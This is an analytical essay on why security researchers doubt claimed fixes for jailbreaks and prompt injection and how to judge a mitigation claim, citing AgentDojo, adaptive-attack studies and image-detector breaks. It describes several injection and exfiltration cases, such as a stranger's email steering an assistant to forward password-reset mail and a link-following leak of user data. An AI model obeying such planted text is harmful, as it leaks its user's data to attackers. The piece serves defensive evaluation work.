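# Why security researchers distrust proposed fixes for language model attacks, and how to evaluate a mitigation claim

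## What it means to claim a fix for a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Companies also build them into agents, which are models connected to tools such as an email account or a web browser. A jailbreak is an attack in which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes a model act against its user or operator. Both are model-level attacks, which work through the model's input or through changes to its weights (the numbers set during training) and don't need a bug in the surrounding software.

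Researchers and companies have published many defences against both attacks, and often report that these stop almost every attempt. Security researchers tend to presume that the next such report is wrong, with some reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Whether the presumption is fair depends on what the defenders claimed, because "this defence works" can mean several things.

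### Instructions and data in one stream

Unlike a database engine, a language model does not distinguish commands from data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, as David C explained for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the system has fetched all arrive as one sequence. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) write a prompt as p = s ‖ x, where the instruction s is joined end to end with the data x. An attacker who controls part of x can put a second instruction there.

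Chat systems wrap each passage in tags that give its source (system, user, tool output), and training is supposed to teach the model to give each source a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the model's internal representation of a passage's source. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they wrapped a short gardening conversation entirely in user tags, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifier still gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning, so style had overridden the tag. This result comes from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also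 found that attempts to make an agent leak data succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

### Who attacks whom

In his blog series *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes an imaginary assistant, Marvin, that can read, summarise and send its owner's email.

Suppose the owner asks Marvin for a message that would trick a colleague into giving up a password, and the model refuses. The owner then presents the same request as a scene for a novel, and the model writes the message. In this attack, called a jailbreak, the user bypasses the developer's rules and the colleague is harmed. The attack disproves the assumption that a refusal learned on plain requests carries over to disguised ones.

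Now suppose the owner is honest and wants a summary of the morning's mail. One email, from a stranger, asks Marvin to find messages about password resets and forward them. If the model acts on the request, the stranger has used the owner's powers without direct access to the assistant. The attack breaks the assumption that the model will treat fetched text only as data and not as instructions. This is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types into the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing Chat.

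The jailbreaker reads each reply and can keep rephrasing. The stranger usually has to write the email without knowing what the owner will ask, and may learn only whether it worked. A defence's success against one of these attackers may therefore be weak evidence that it will stop the other.

The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks. Willison (2024) called this a misclassification, and he has complained that people keep using one term for the other. When reading a claim, it is safer to ask who is attacking whom than to trust the label.

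### Five families of defence

The easiest defences to add are instructions in the prompt, an approach Willison calls "prompt begging". The developer puts delimiters around fetched text and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them, or repeats the user's request at the end, after the fetched text. These defences assume that the model will follow the developer's words over the attacker's, even though it receives both as text.

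Training-based fixes change the model itself. The ordinary training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is one example. Against prompt injection, developers fine-tune models on examples that contain injected instructions and reward responses that ignore those instructions. One such method, Instruction Hierarchy, trains a model to rank system instructions above lower-priority text, and OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. Such training relies on future attacks resembling the training examples closely enough.

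A filter is a separate program or model that classifies inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Many are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Filters are popular because developers can add them without changing the main model. They depend on attacks looking different from ordinary text, but a malicious email that describes forwarding as a routine office procedure may look ordinary.

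Other defences use a secret to check for an attack. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a hidden key and an instruction to repeat it while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy one. Tool calls that appear in both runs must have come from the data. These defences rely on the attacker not knowing the check, or at least not being able to write text that has a different effect during the check.

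System-level defences restrict what an agent can do, whatever an attacker persuades the model to attempt. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple one called a tool filter. Before reading any untrusted text, the agent picks the tools that the task requires and loses access to the rest. If asked to summarise the mail, Marvin would keep the tool for reading mail but lose the one for sending it, leaving no way to carry out the stranger's request. This defence works only if the actions needed for the task can be identified in advance and are not enough to carry out the attack.

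### The parts of a mitigation claim

A mitigation claim is a statement of how much a defence reduces a specific attack by a specific kind of attacker, and what drawbacks the defence has. The threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal values. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and sees either the scores the model gives to possible next tokens or only the finished text. Nasr and colleagues allow attackers a lot of computation because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, and they do not count a defence as strong if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

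*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much more limited attacker, who can write to at least one place the agent will read, such as a hotel review or an email. This attacker does not know the user's request or which defence is running, and sees only whether an attempt succeeded. Another language model rewrites the attack text over six rounds. Both threat models are reasonable, but a defence that works against the second attacker may still fail against the first, so a result means little unless the reader knows which attacker was used in the test.

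The usual measure of a fix is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker's goal is reached. For filters, the reported figure is often the share of malicious texts they flag. The two figures can differ because a text that the filter misses may still fail to make the model do what the attacker wants.

The drawback of a defence is mostly that it reduces utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. Jia and colleagues point out that some papers show only that the defended and undefended models compare equally well with a reference model, though both might be poor. They ask for scores on tasks with known answers and, for filters, the rate of false alarms on clean text.

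Here is an example, with invented numbers, of a complete claim for Marvin that someone could test and try to prove false. Against an outsider who can place text in one incoming email, sees only whether the attack worked, and has up to 50 attempts per test scenario, the filter cuts the share of scenarios in which private mail leaves the account from 40% to 5%. Marvin completes 66% of ordinary tasks with the filter, down from 70% without it.

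### Patch, mitigation and fix

Some claimed fixes are patches, which stop one attack or a few close variants. For example, early developers added a line to the prompt that turned a feature off, and attackers responded with a line that turned it back on. Blocklists of known phrases are also patches, and David C warns against relying on them because attackers can keep rephrasing.

A mitigation makes an attack less likely or less harmful. Marking fetched text as data is a mitigation because it makes injection harder, and so is removing one of the ways an injection can do damage. In January 2024, Willison described an injection that made Amazon's Q assistant output a link carrying the earlier conversation to an attacker's site. Amazon stopped the assistant from outputting links at all. The change doesn't stop the model from following an attacker's instructions, but the attacker can no longer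 collect the conversation through a link.

A fix removes a class of attack. In SQL injection, the standard example, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a field on a web page. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values to the database engine separately, so that no value can become a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a fix of this kind, because a model has no such separation to enforce. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without those privileges can manipulate into using them on their behalf, and calls it inherently confusable. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, likewise wrote in an October 2025 post, reproduced by Willison, that prompt injection remained unsolved.

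Whether a mitigation is a fix depends on how you define the class of attacks. Removing an assistant's ability to send anything fixes attacks that make it forward mail to a stranger, but the stranger can still make its summary false. I think much of the disagreement in the literature over whether attacks are "solved" arises because the evidence covers a narrower class than the headline.

### Static attack sets and AgentDojo

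Most numbers in published claims come from static attack sets, which are fixed lists of attacks written before the defence was tested and not changed in response to it. They take little effort to run, and different laboratories can use them to run the same test. For prompt injection, much of this testing happens in AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built as a simulated workplace for agents.

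It has four environments: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds made-up data and tools that read or change it. A user task is something that an honest person might ask for, such as a count of the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending out a security code. The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

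| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the attack text goes into a placeholder where an outsider could plausibly have written, such as an email body. The agent then works on the user's task, and ordinary code checks the result, for example whether the message was sent or the money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

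AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any harmful side effect. Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A tool filter reduced targeted ASR on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter could not have blocked every attack, because in 17% of the cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

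Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. Its makers wanted others to add attacks rather than treat it as a static set. One reason they gave was that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. Many later papers nevertheless ran only the text that came with the package, as Ma and colleagues complain.

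### "Our filter blocks 99% of prompt injections"

A sentence like this could stand on any vendor's page, and most of a mitigation claim is missing from it.

How well a defence appears to block injections depends on which injections were tested. Jia and colleagues found that several defences had performed well largely because they were tested with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a set phrase. Small changes in wording also matter a great deal. In AgentDojo, an injected message succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it didn't name the model, but in only 23.7% when it addressed the model as Claude. A vendor who tests with badly aimed attacks can therefore report about half the attack success rate without improving the defence.

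A figure like 99% also doesn't show how many tries the attacker had, or whether the attacker could learn from them. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a prompt injection filter, in front of GPT-4o-mini. AgentDojo's own attack never succeeded, but attacks rewritten over six rounds against the defended agent succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Willison considers even 99% "a failing grade", because a determined attacker will keep trying until they find the 1% that gets through.

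The claim is also missing the model behind the filter. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks got past both PIGuard and the model in only 4.6% of cases. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, AgentDojo's own attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases, so a test of that model behind a filter that does nothing would still show more than 99% of the attacks failing.

Finally, the sentence omits any effect on legitimate work. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tried, because the filters removed harmless content that the agent needed. A filter that blocked every email would stop all injections that arrive by email, but it would also make Marvin useless to its owner.

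## The argument for presuming that a new defence will fail

Even if the vendor supplied everything missing from that sentence, many security researchers would still expect the filter to fail, for five reasons. An attacker can study a defence before deciding how to attack it. The model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. A filter made from another model can go wrong in similar ways. Most earlier defences failed once someone seriously attacked them. The people who publish success rates benefit from favourable ones. These reasons differ in strength, and some apply only to certain kinds of defence.

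### The attacker chooses last

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for an army's cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. The system included the tables, code books and machines, but not the key, which the correspondents can change. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army has to give its code book to so many people that it might lose a copy in any engagement, even if nobody is disloyal. He wanted a cipher that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

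Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system's security must rest on the choice of key alone, and that its designers should assume everything else is public. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, also gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system".

Most defences for language models have no equivalent of a cryptographic key that the owner can change after an attack. A filter relies on what it learned during training, so if an attacker finds a way past it, the owner has to retrain or replace it. Defences with a hidden check, such as Data Sentinel, have a secret that the owner can change, but changing it won't help if an attacker can write text that passes the check whatever the secret is.

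Designers are also badly placed to find the weaknesses in their own work. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, told amateur cipher designers that anyone can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break", but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. The writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, though Charles Babbage had made a similar remark in 1864. In *Schneier's Law* (2011), Schneier objects specifically to people treating their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable. His team spent over 1,000 hours analysing their cipher Twofish, partly by breaking simplified versions of it, and he credited its strength to that work more than to the design.

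A company that runs a filter can reply that it doesn't have to publish the filter. It can also watch for failed attempts, ban accounts and change the filter after an attack, so the attacker no longer chooses last. David C recommends such monitoring because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failed ones may give an early warning.

Kerckhoffs answered a similar objection. Some authorities argued that a cipher only needed to last three or four hours, since orders soon go out of date, and that the army could always change the key. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and that breaking one message exposes every other message sent with the same key. He also thought it unwise to count on changing keys during a long campaign. Similarly, an injection that gets past a widely sold filter may work against every customer until the vendor notices.

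Keeping a filter secret may not help much. The attacker in Ma and colleagues' tests didn't know which filter was running and still got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases. Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrecy and, as Petitcolas points out, only requires designers to treat the method as public while they are creating it. A vendor can keep its filter private as an extra precaution, but the mitigation claim should hold even if the filter were public.

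### No boundary between instructions and data

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt safer defaults. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have a similar cure, because a language model doesn't separate commands from data as a database engine does. He therefore tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

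This argument is only about guarantees. A model could lack any firm boundary and still hardly ever obey a stranger's text. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge in which some 2,000 people tried to extract secrets from Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and its prompt included a few rules about what it must never do because of an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. Willison thought this suggested that the laboratories' training had made such attacks much harder, but he noted that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too.

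Text that a model comes across can still disrupt its work. The security company Tracebit planted short passages in decoy credentials to stop AI agents that were attacking an imitation of a company's cloud account. *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (Help Net Security, July 2026) reports that agents running on Opus 4.8 took full control of the account in 93% of runs without the passages and in none with them. The passages touched on sensitive subjects and triggered the models' own refusals. An outsider's text therefore made the models abandon their operator's task, although this isn't evidence that they obey strangers.

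The missing boundary between instructions and data explains prompt injection much better than it explains jailbreaks. A jailbreaker is the user, whose messages the model is supposed to treat as instructions, so even a perfect boundary would not stop them. There must be other reasons to expect a jailbreak defence to fail. The missing boundary is also a weaker reason to doubt a system-level defence, which doesn't rely on the model to tell instructions from data.

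### Checking a model with another model

Soon after Willison coined the term "prompt injection", people began suggesting to him that a second model could solve the problem by inspecting the input or the output. *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022) describes an attack by Marco Bueno that contained one message for the main model and another for the detector. The attack showed that a detector may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to examine. Willison also pointed out that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so there is no way to know whether the second model has fixed the vulnerability. By contrast, when a defence against SQL injection fails, somebody has made a mistake that has a known fix.

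Bueno's attack would not work on every filter. Many filters are classifiers that only output a score, so they can't follow an instruction to report that all is well. They can still misjudge wording unlike their training examples, and the attacker then has to find wording that the classifier passes and the main model obeys.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called 99% a failing grade for models trained on earlier injections, and that view still applies to these classifiers. As a rough estimate, suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker would then have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. The odds should be better for an attacker who learns from each failure and worse for one who keeps sending near copies of the same text.

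Defenders can answer that they don't rely on the filter alone. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and the model behind it fails to resist 1% of those that get through, only one attack in 10,000 should succeed. This calculation assumes the two failures are independent, which may be roughly true for a fixed list of attacks. But an attacker who tests against the whole system will look for attacks that get past both the filter and the model.

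What the filter replaces also matters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier model reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. In a study that Willison described in August 2026, Anthropic slipped a clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he pointed to the 11% that it would have let through. Blocking 89% is a large gain when an agent deletes the wrong files by accident, because the agent isn't looking for gaps in the classifier, but an attacker can keep trying until they find an action that it misses.

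Willison's standard is too strict for some uses. He granted in 2022 that a 95% effective defence may be good enough for some applications, and that it may not matter if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. The standard makes more sense for an assistant like Marvin, where one successful attack could leak the owner's mail.

### The record of earlier defences

Much of the evidence that defences fail comes from studies like that of Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the 12 defences they attacked. Researchers had already spent years breaking defences for image classifiers, programs that recognise what a picture shows.

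The defences that researchers have attacked are not a random sample. According to Schneier, cryptographers look at algorithms that are interesting or likely to yield publishable results. If researchers who study language models do the same, they may prefer defences that look easy to break, and they may not publish attacks that fail. Suppose researchers had attacked 20 of 100 published defences and broken 18. The failure rate among the attacked defences would be 90%, but among all 100 it could be anything from 18% to 98%.

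Selection bias could also make the failure rate look too low. The ciphers that Schneier's colleagues examined came from respected designers, large public systems and the academic literature, while those they ignored came mostly from unknown designers. He saw about two new amateur ciphers a week and thought each had only a slim chance of being secure. If researchers mainly attack the best-known defences for language models, the ones they ignore are probably no stronger. Nobody seems to know which bias is larger. The selection objection is a good reason not to quote 90% as the failure rate of all defences, but it isn't evidence that any particular untested defence works.

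The record from image classifiers is a weaker guide. An attacker with access to a classifier's internal values can calculate tiny changes to an image's pixels that alter the classifier's answer. Words can't change by such small amounts, and an outsider attacking a commercial language model usually can't see its internal values. On the other hand, Willison pointed out that anyone who can type English can construct an attack on a language model, and that other people can quickly adapt it. The image record is perhaps most useful as evidence of how easily careful researchers can overrate a defence they have tested only against older attacks, a mistake they can also make with language models even if the image attacks don't transfer.

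The record can also go out of date. A defence that failed around a 2024 model might do better around a 2026 model that has had more training against injections. Neither the old failure nor the newer training can replace a test of the defence with the new model.

### Who gains from a good number

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff gives what he admits is a somewhat speculative account of how security companies sell the filters they often call guardrails. A large company's head of security worries about prompt injection and contacts a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's models and finds failures, as such tools always do. It then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack. According to Schulhoff, the evidence for this usually comes from a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to attack other models, so the guardrail looks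 much better than it is. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison is also "deeply suspicious" of these products and their claims to catch 95% of attacks.

Schulhoff has something to sell as well. He runs HackAPrompt, a platform for crowdsourced red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses). He also teaches paid courses on the subject that lead to a certification exam, and his team offers private red-teaming and security advice to companies. A reader who concludes that guardrails don't work and that their company needs an expert is a possible customer. But some of his views run against this interest, since he tells most companies that these attacks aren't a concern for them and considers most research into new attacks useless.

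One of his arguments is also weak. He estimates the number of possible prompts as a one followed by a million zeros, so a guardrail that stopped 99% of them would still let through more than anyone could test. But almost all of those prompts are harmless gibberish. A guardrail should be judged by how long an attacker has to search for a prompt that works.

Attackers also build careers on their results. Schneier advised unknown cryptographers to earn a reputation by publishing breaks of existing ciphers. A financial or professional interest doesn't make either side's results false, but it is a reason to give more weight to tests by people who gain nothing from the outcome.

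A vendor can respond by paying outsiders to run the test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code on 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. This addresses the complaint that vendors choose their own test questions, though Anthropic still paid for the work. Willison said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

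Later in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack exploited the assumption that a harmless-looking command is safe regardless of which files it loads. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison first discussed this as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed malicious instructions. Rehberger's attack therefore doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720, but Anthropic's test covered a narrower class of attack than Claude Code users have to worry about.

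### How far a passed test should raise confidence

Bayes' rule shows how to update the probability that a defence works after seeing a test result. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 new defences (5%) are robust, meaning that they hold against the attacker named in the claim, and the other 1,900 are weak. Suppose also that 95% of the robust defences pass a static test, and that 80% of the weak ones pass it too, because their designers already knew about similar attacks. Then 95 robust and 1,520 weak defences pass. Only 95 of these 1,615 are robust, or about 5.9%, so passing the test raises the probability that a defence is robust by less than one percentage point.

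Now suppose that 10% of the weak defences pass an adaptive test, in which the attacker designs or optimises attacks against the particular defence, and that the robust ones pass as often as before. Then 95 robust and 190 weak defences pass, so about 33% of the defences that pass are robust.

In general, if R means "robust" and W means "weak",

P(R | pass) = P(pass | R) P(R) / [P(pass | R) P(R) + P(pass | W) P(W)].

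The value of a test depends on how many times more often robust defences pass it than weak ones do. This ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, for the static test and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, for the adaptive test. For a designer's own test, the case Schneier's law describes, the ratio is near 1. Designers keep changing a defence until they can no longer break it, so almost every weak defence that is published has passed its designer's test.

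The table repeats the calculation for an optimist who thinks 30% of new defences are robust. It assumes throughout that 95% of robust defences pass.

| Test | Weak defences that pass | Chance of being robust after a pass, starting from 5% | Chance of being robust after a pass, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own test | 95% | 5% | 30% |
| Static test | 80% | 6% | 34% |
| Adaptive test | 10% | 33% | 80% |

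The optimist and the pessimist disagree strongly about whether to trust a new defence, and the selection objection is partly about which of them is right. But both should agree that passing a static test is only weak evidence that the defence works.

The 33% figure depends heavily on the quality of the adaptive test. If the attackers are hurried and half of the weak defences pass, a pass raises the probability from 5% to only 9%. Even with the better test, two out of three defences that passed would be weak. A second adaptive test with the same pass rates would raise 33% to 83% if the weak defences that survived the first test were no more likely than other weak defences to survive the second. A second team using the same methods would add much less.

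### Presuming failure without ruling out success

Researchers who presume that a new defence will fail can use that as an excuse not to examine it. Schneier wrote that ciphers posted online by unknown designers "won't get a second glance", and he would ask the designer of a new system what they had broken before. He accepted that even amateurs sometimes design strong ciphers, so experts who judge designs this way save a lot of time but will miss some good work.

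Schulhoff's article mistakenly dismissed CaMeL, a system-level defence from Google DeepMind. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone. Ordinary code then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against a set of rules before sensitive actions. Schulhoff described CaMeL as a way of choosing permissions in advance, and argued that it would fail when a task involved both reading and sending email. In February 2026 he added a note admitting that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack he had described does not work against it.

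Other sceptics were more positive about CaMeL. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it seemed like an important advance, and Willison called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't just add more AI. Its designers did not claim to have solved prompt injection completely. Users have to write and maintain the security rules, and they may get so tired of approving actions that they approve everything.

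Presuming that a defence will fail until someone has tested it is therefore different from believing that nothing can work. In the Bayesian example, a sceptic who starts at 5% can end up fairly confident after two good tests, but someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever the tests show. According to Help Net Security, the prevailing view among security researchers is that prompt injection "can't be prevented", which sounds like the second position. The evidence for that view is mostly about what a model can guarantee on its own, and David C, who shares that pessimism about models, recommends restricting the system's actions with safeguards that don't use a language model.

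Such safeguards need testing too. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to visit only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make it send private data inside an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The attack showed that following an existing link can reveal private data. Anthropic then removed the exception. Unlike a gap in a filter, this one had a clear boundary once someone had found it, and a rule change was enough to close it.

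Cryptographers have long been suspicious of new designs and still produced useful work. In 1998 they were examining 15 candidates for a new encryption standard, AES, in an open competition. Schneier's team entered Twofish and also found attacks on two of its rivals. The organisers could choose a winner even though the participants were trying to break one another's designs. Schneier asked unknown designers who wanted others to analyse their cipher to publish it, compare it with existing ones, and show why it resists each major attack in the literature.

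## What an adaptive attack is, and what a failed attack shows

As the Bayesian example showed, passing an adaptive test means much less if the attackers were hurried. An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker did a poor job, and the reported success rate looks the same in both cases. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem repeatedly between 2017 and 2020, and it now affects tests of language models.

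### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of that defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test the new version with a new adaptive attack.

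People who attack language models often can't find out how a defence works, so the looser definition from the Bayesian example is more useful. By that definition, an attack is adaptive if somebody designs or optimises it against the particular defence. Ma and colleagues' attacker was adaptive in this sense even without knowing which filter was running, because it did its rewriting against the defended agent.

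Suppose that a company puts a new filter in front of Marvin, the email assistant. It could run any of these tests:

| Test | What the tester does | Is it adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Sends Marvin a list of attacks written before the filter existed | No |
| Transferred attack | Optimises text against a different model, then sends it to Marvin | No, unless the tester also copied the filter |
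| Generic optimiser | Runs a standard search program against Marvin with its default settings | Weakly, because the text changes in response to the filter but the search method doesn't |
| Designed attack | Works out what the filter looks for, then changes the search to find text that passes the filter and also persuades the model | Yes |

Whether an attack is adaptive is a separate question from whether the tester has white-box access. A tester who can only send emails is adapting if they work out why each one failed before writing the next, while one who has all of Marvin's weights but runs an old attack with its default settings has hardly adapted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that default settings aren't enough even for the best existing attacks, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences and there is a good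 chance they will work badly against a new one.

These distinctions matter mainly when an attack fails. If an attack from an old list gets past the filter often enough to contradict the mitigation claim, the claim is false, however little effort the tester made. But the attack has to stay within the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues say that beating a defence in a way its designers never claimed to prevent is useful research but doesn't count as breaking it.

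### Ten detectors for altered images

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. In research on image classifiers, the alteration was usually too small for a person to notice. Most attempts to make classifiers label these images correctly had failed by 2017, so designers had started trying to detect and reject them instead, much as a filter does with prompts.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew its type and training method but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Even against the unaware attacker, six detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness,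 three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector was a classifier with an extra category for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered pictures of handwritten digits. The informed attacker succeeded every time, and had to distort the pictures only about 10% more than to fool the unprotected classifier.

Another detector took more work to break. It ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the detector into one mathematical function and searched for images that fooled both. This approach had worked on earlier detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the resulting images.

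They looked into why the search had failed rather than reporting that the detector was partly robust, and found that the combined function was badly scaled for their search method. They then searched instead for images that fooled many randomly thinned versions of the network at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector did make attacks harder. On small colour photographs, the attacker needed about five times as much distortion, though people still couldn't see it. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. The least effective detectors were the ones that used another neural network to spot attacks. Modern prompt filters use the same general idea, though the results for image detectors are weaker evidence of how well prompt filters work.

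### How a defence can hide errors from an attacker

To see how an attack can fail against a weak defence, it helps to know how the attacker searches. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and L(x, y) the loss, a number that increases as the classifier gets the image more wrong. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels increase the loss fastest. A standard attack starts from the original image and repeats this step:

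x(i+1) = Proj[ x(i) + α · normalise(∇L(x(i), y)) ]

Here α sets the size of the step, "normalise" gives every step the same length, and "Proj" brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. After perhaps 1,000 steps, the attacker checks whether the classifier gives the wrong answer.

This search needs a useful gradient. Some defences make the gradient useless without fixing the classifier's errors, so adversarial images still exist near the original but the search can't find them. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients when it results from the defence's design.

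Thermometer encoding is a clear example. It replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten places a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A very small change in brightness usually leaves the row, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether to brighten or darken the pixel. The designers' own attack could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it left the classifier with 50% accuracy.

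Athalye and colleagues used the real thermometer encoding to calculate the classifier's answer, but a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. The approximate gradient was good enough to guide the search, and accuracy fell to 0%. The encoding had not measurably changed the number of adversarial images.

Randomness can have a similar effect. One defence resized each image by a random amount and added random padding, so a gradient calculated for one random choice was unreliable for the next. The designers tested the defence by attacking a small set of fixed choices, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Defences that pass an image through a long chain of calculations can also make the gradient vanish or explode.

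The study covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Their attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time.

They could not disprove the claims for the other two defences, which used adversarial training (training the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them). One still had 47% accuracy under attack. Its designers had also checked for all the known signs of obfuscated gradients, so there was good reason to think that the defence had made the attacks fail.

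A weak attack can also make adversarial training less effective. The designers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The combined model had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

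Designers responded to these studies by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this better testing had produced better defences. They chose 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

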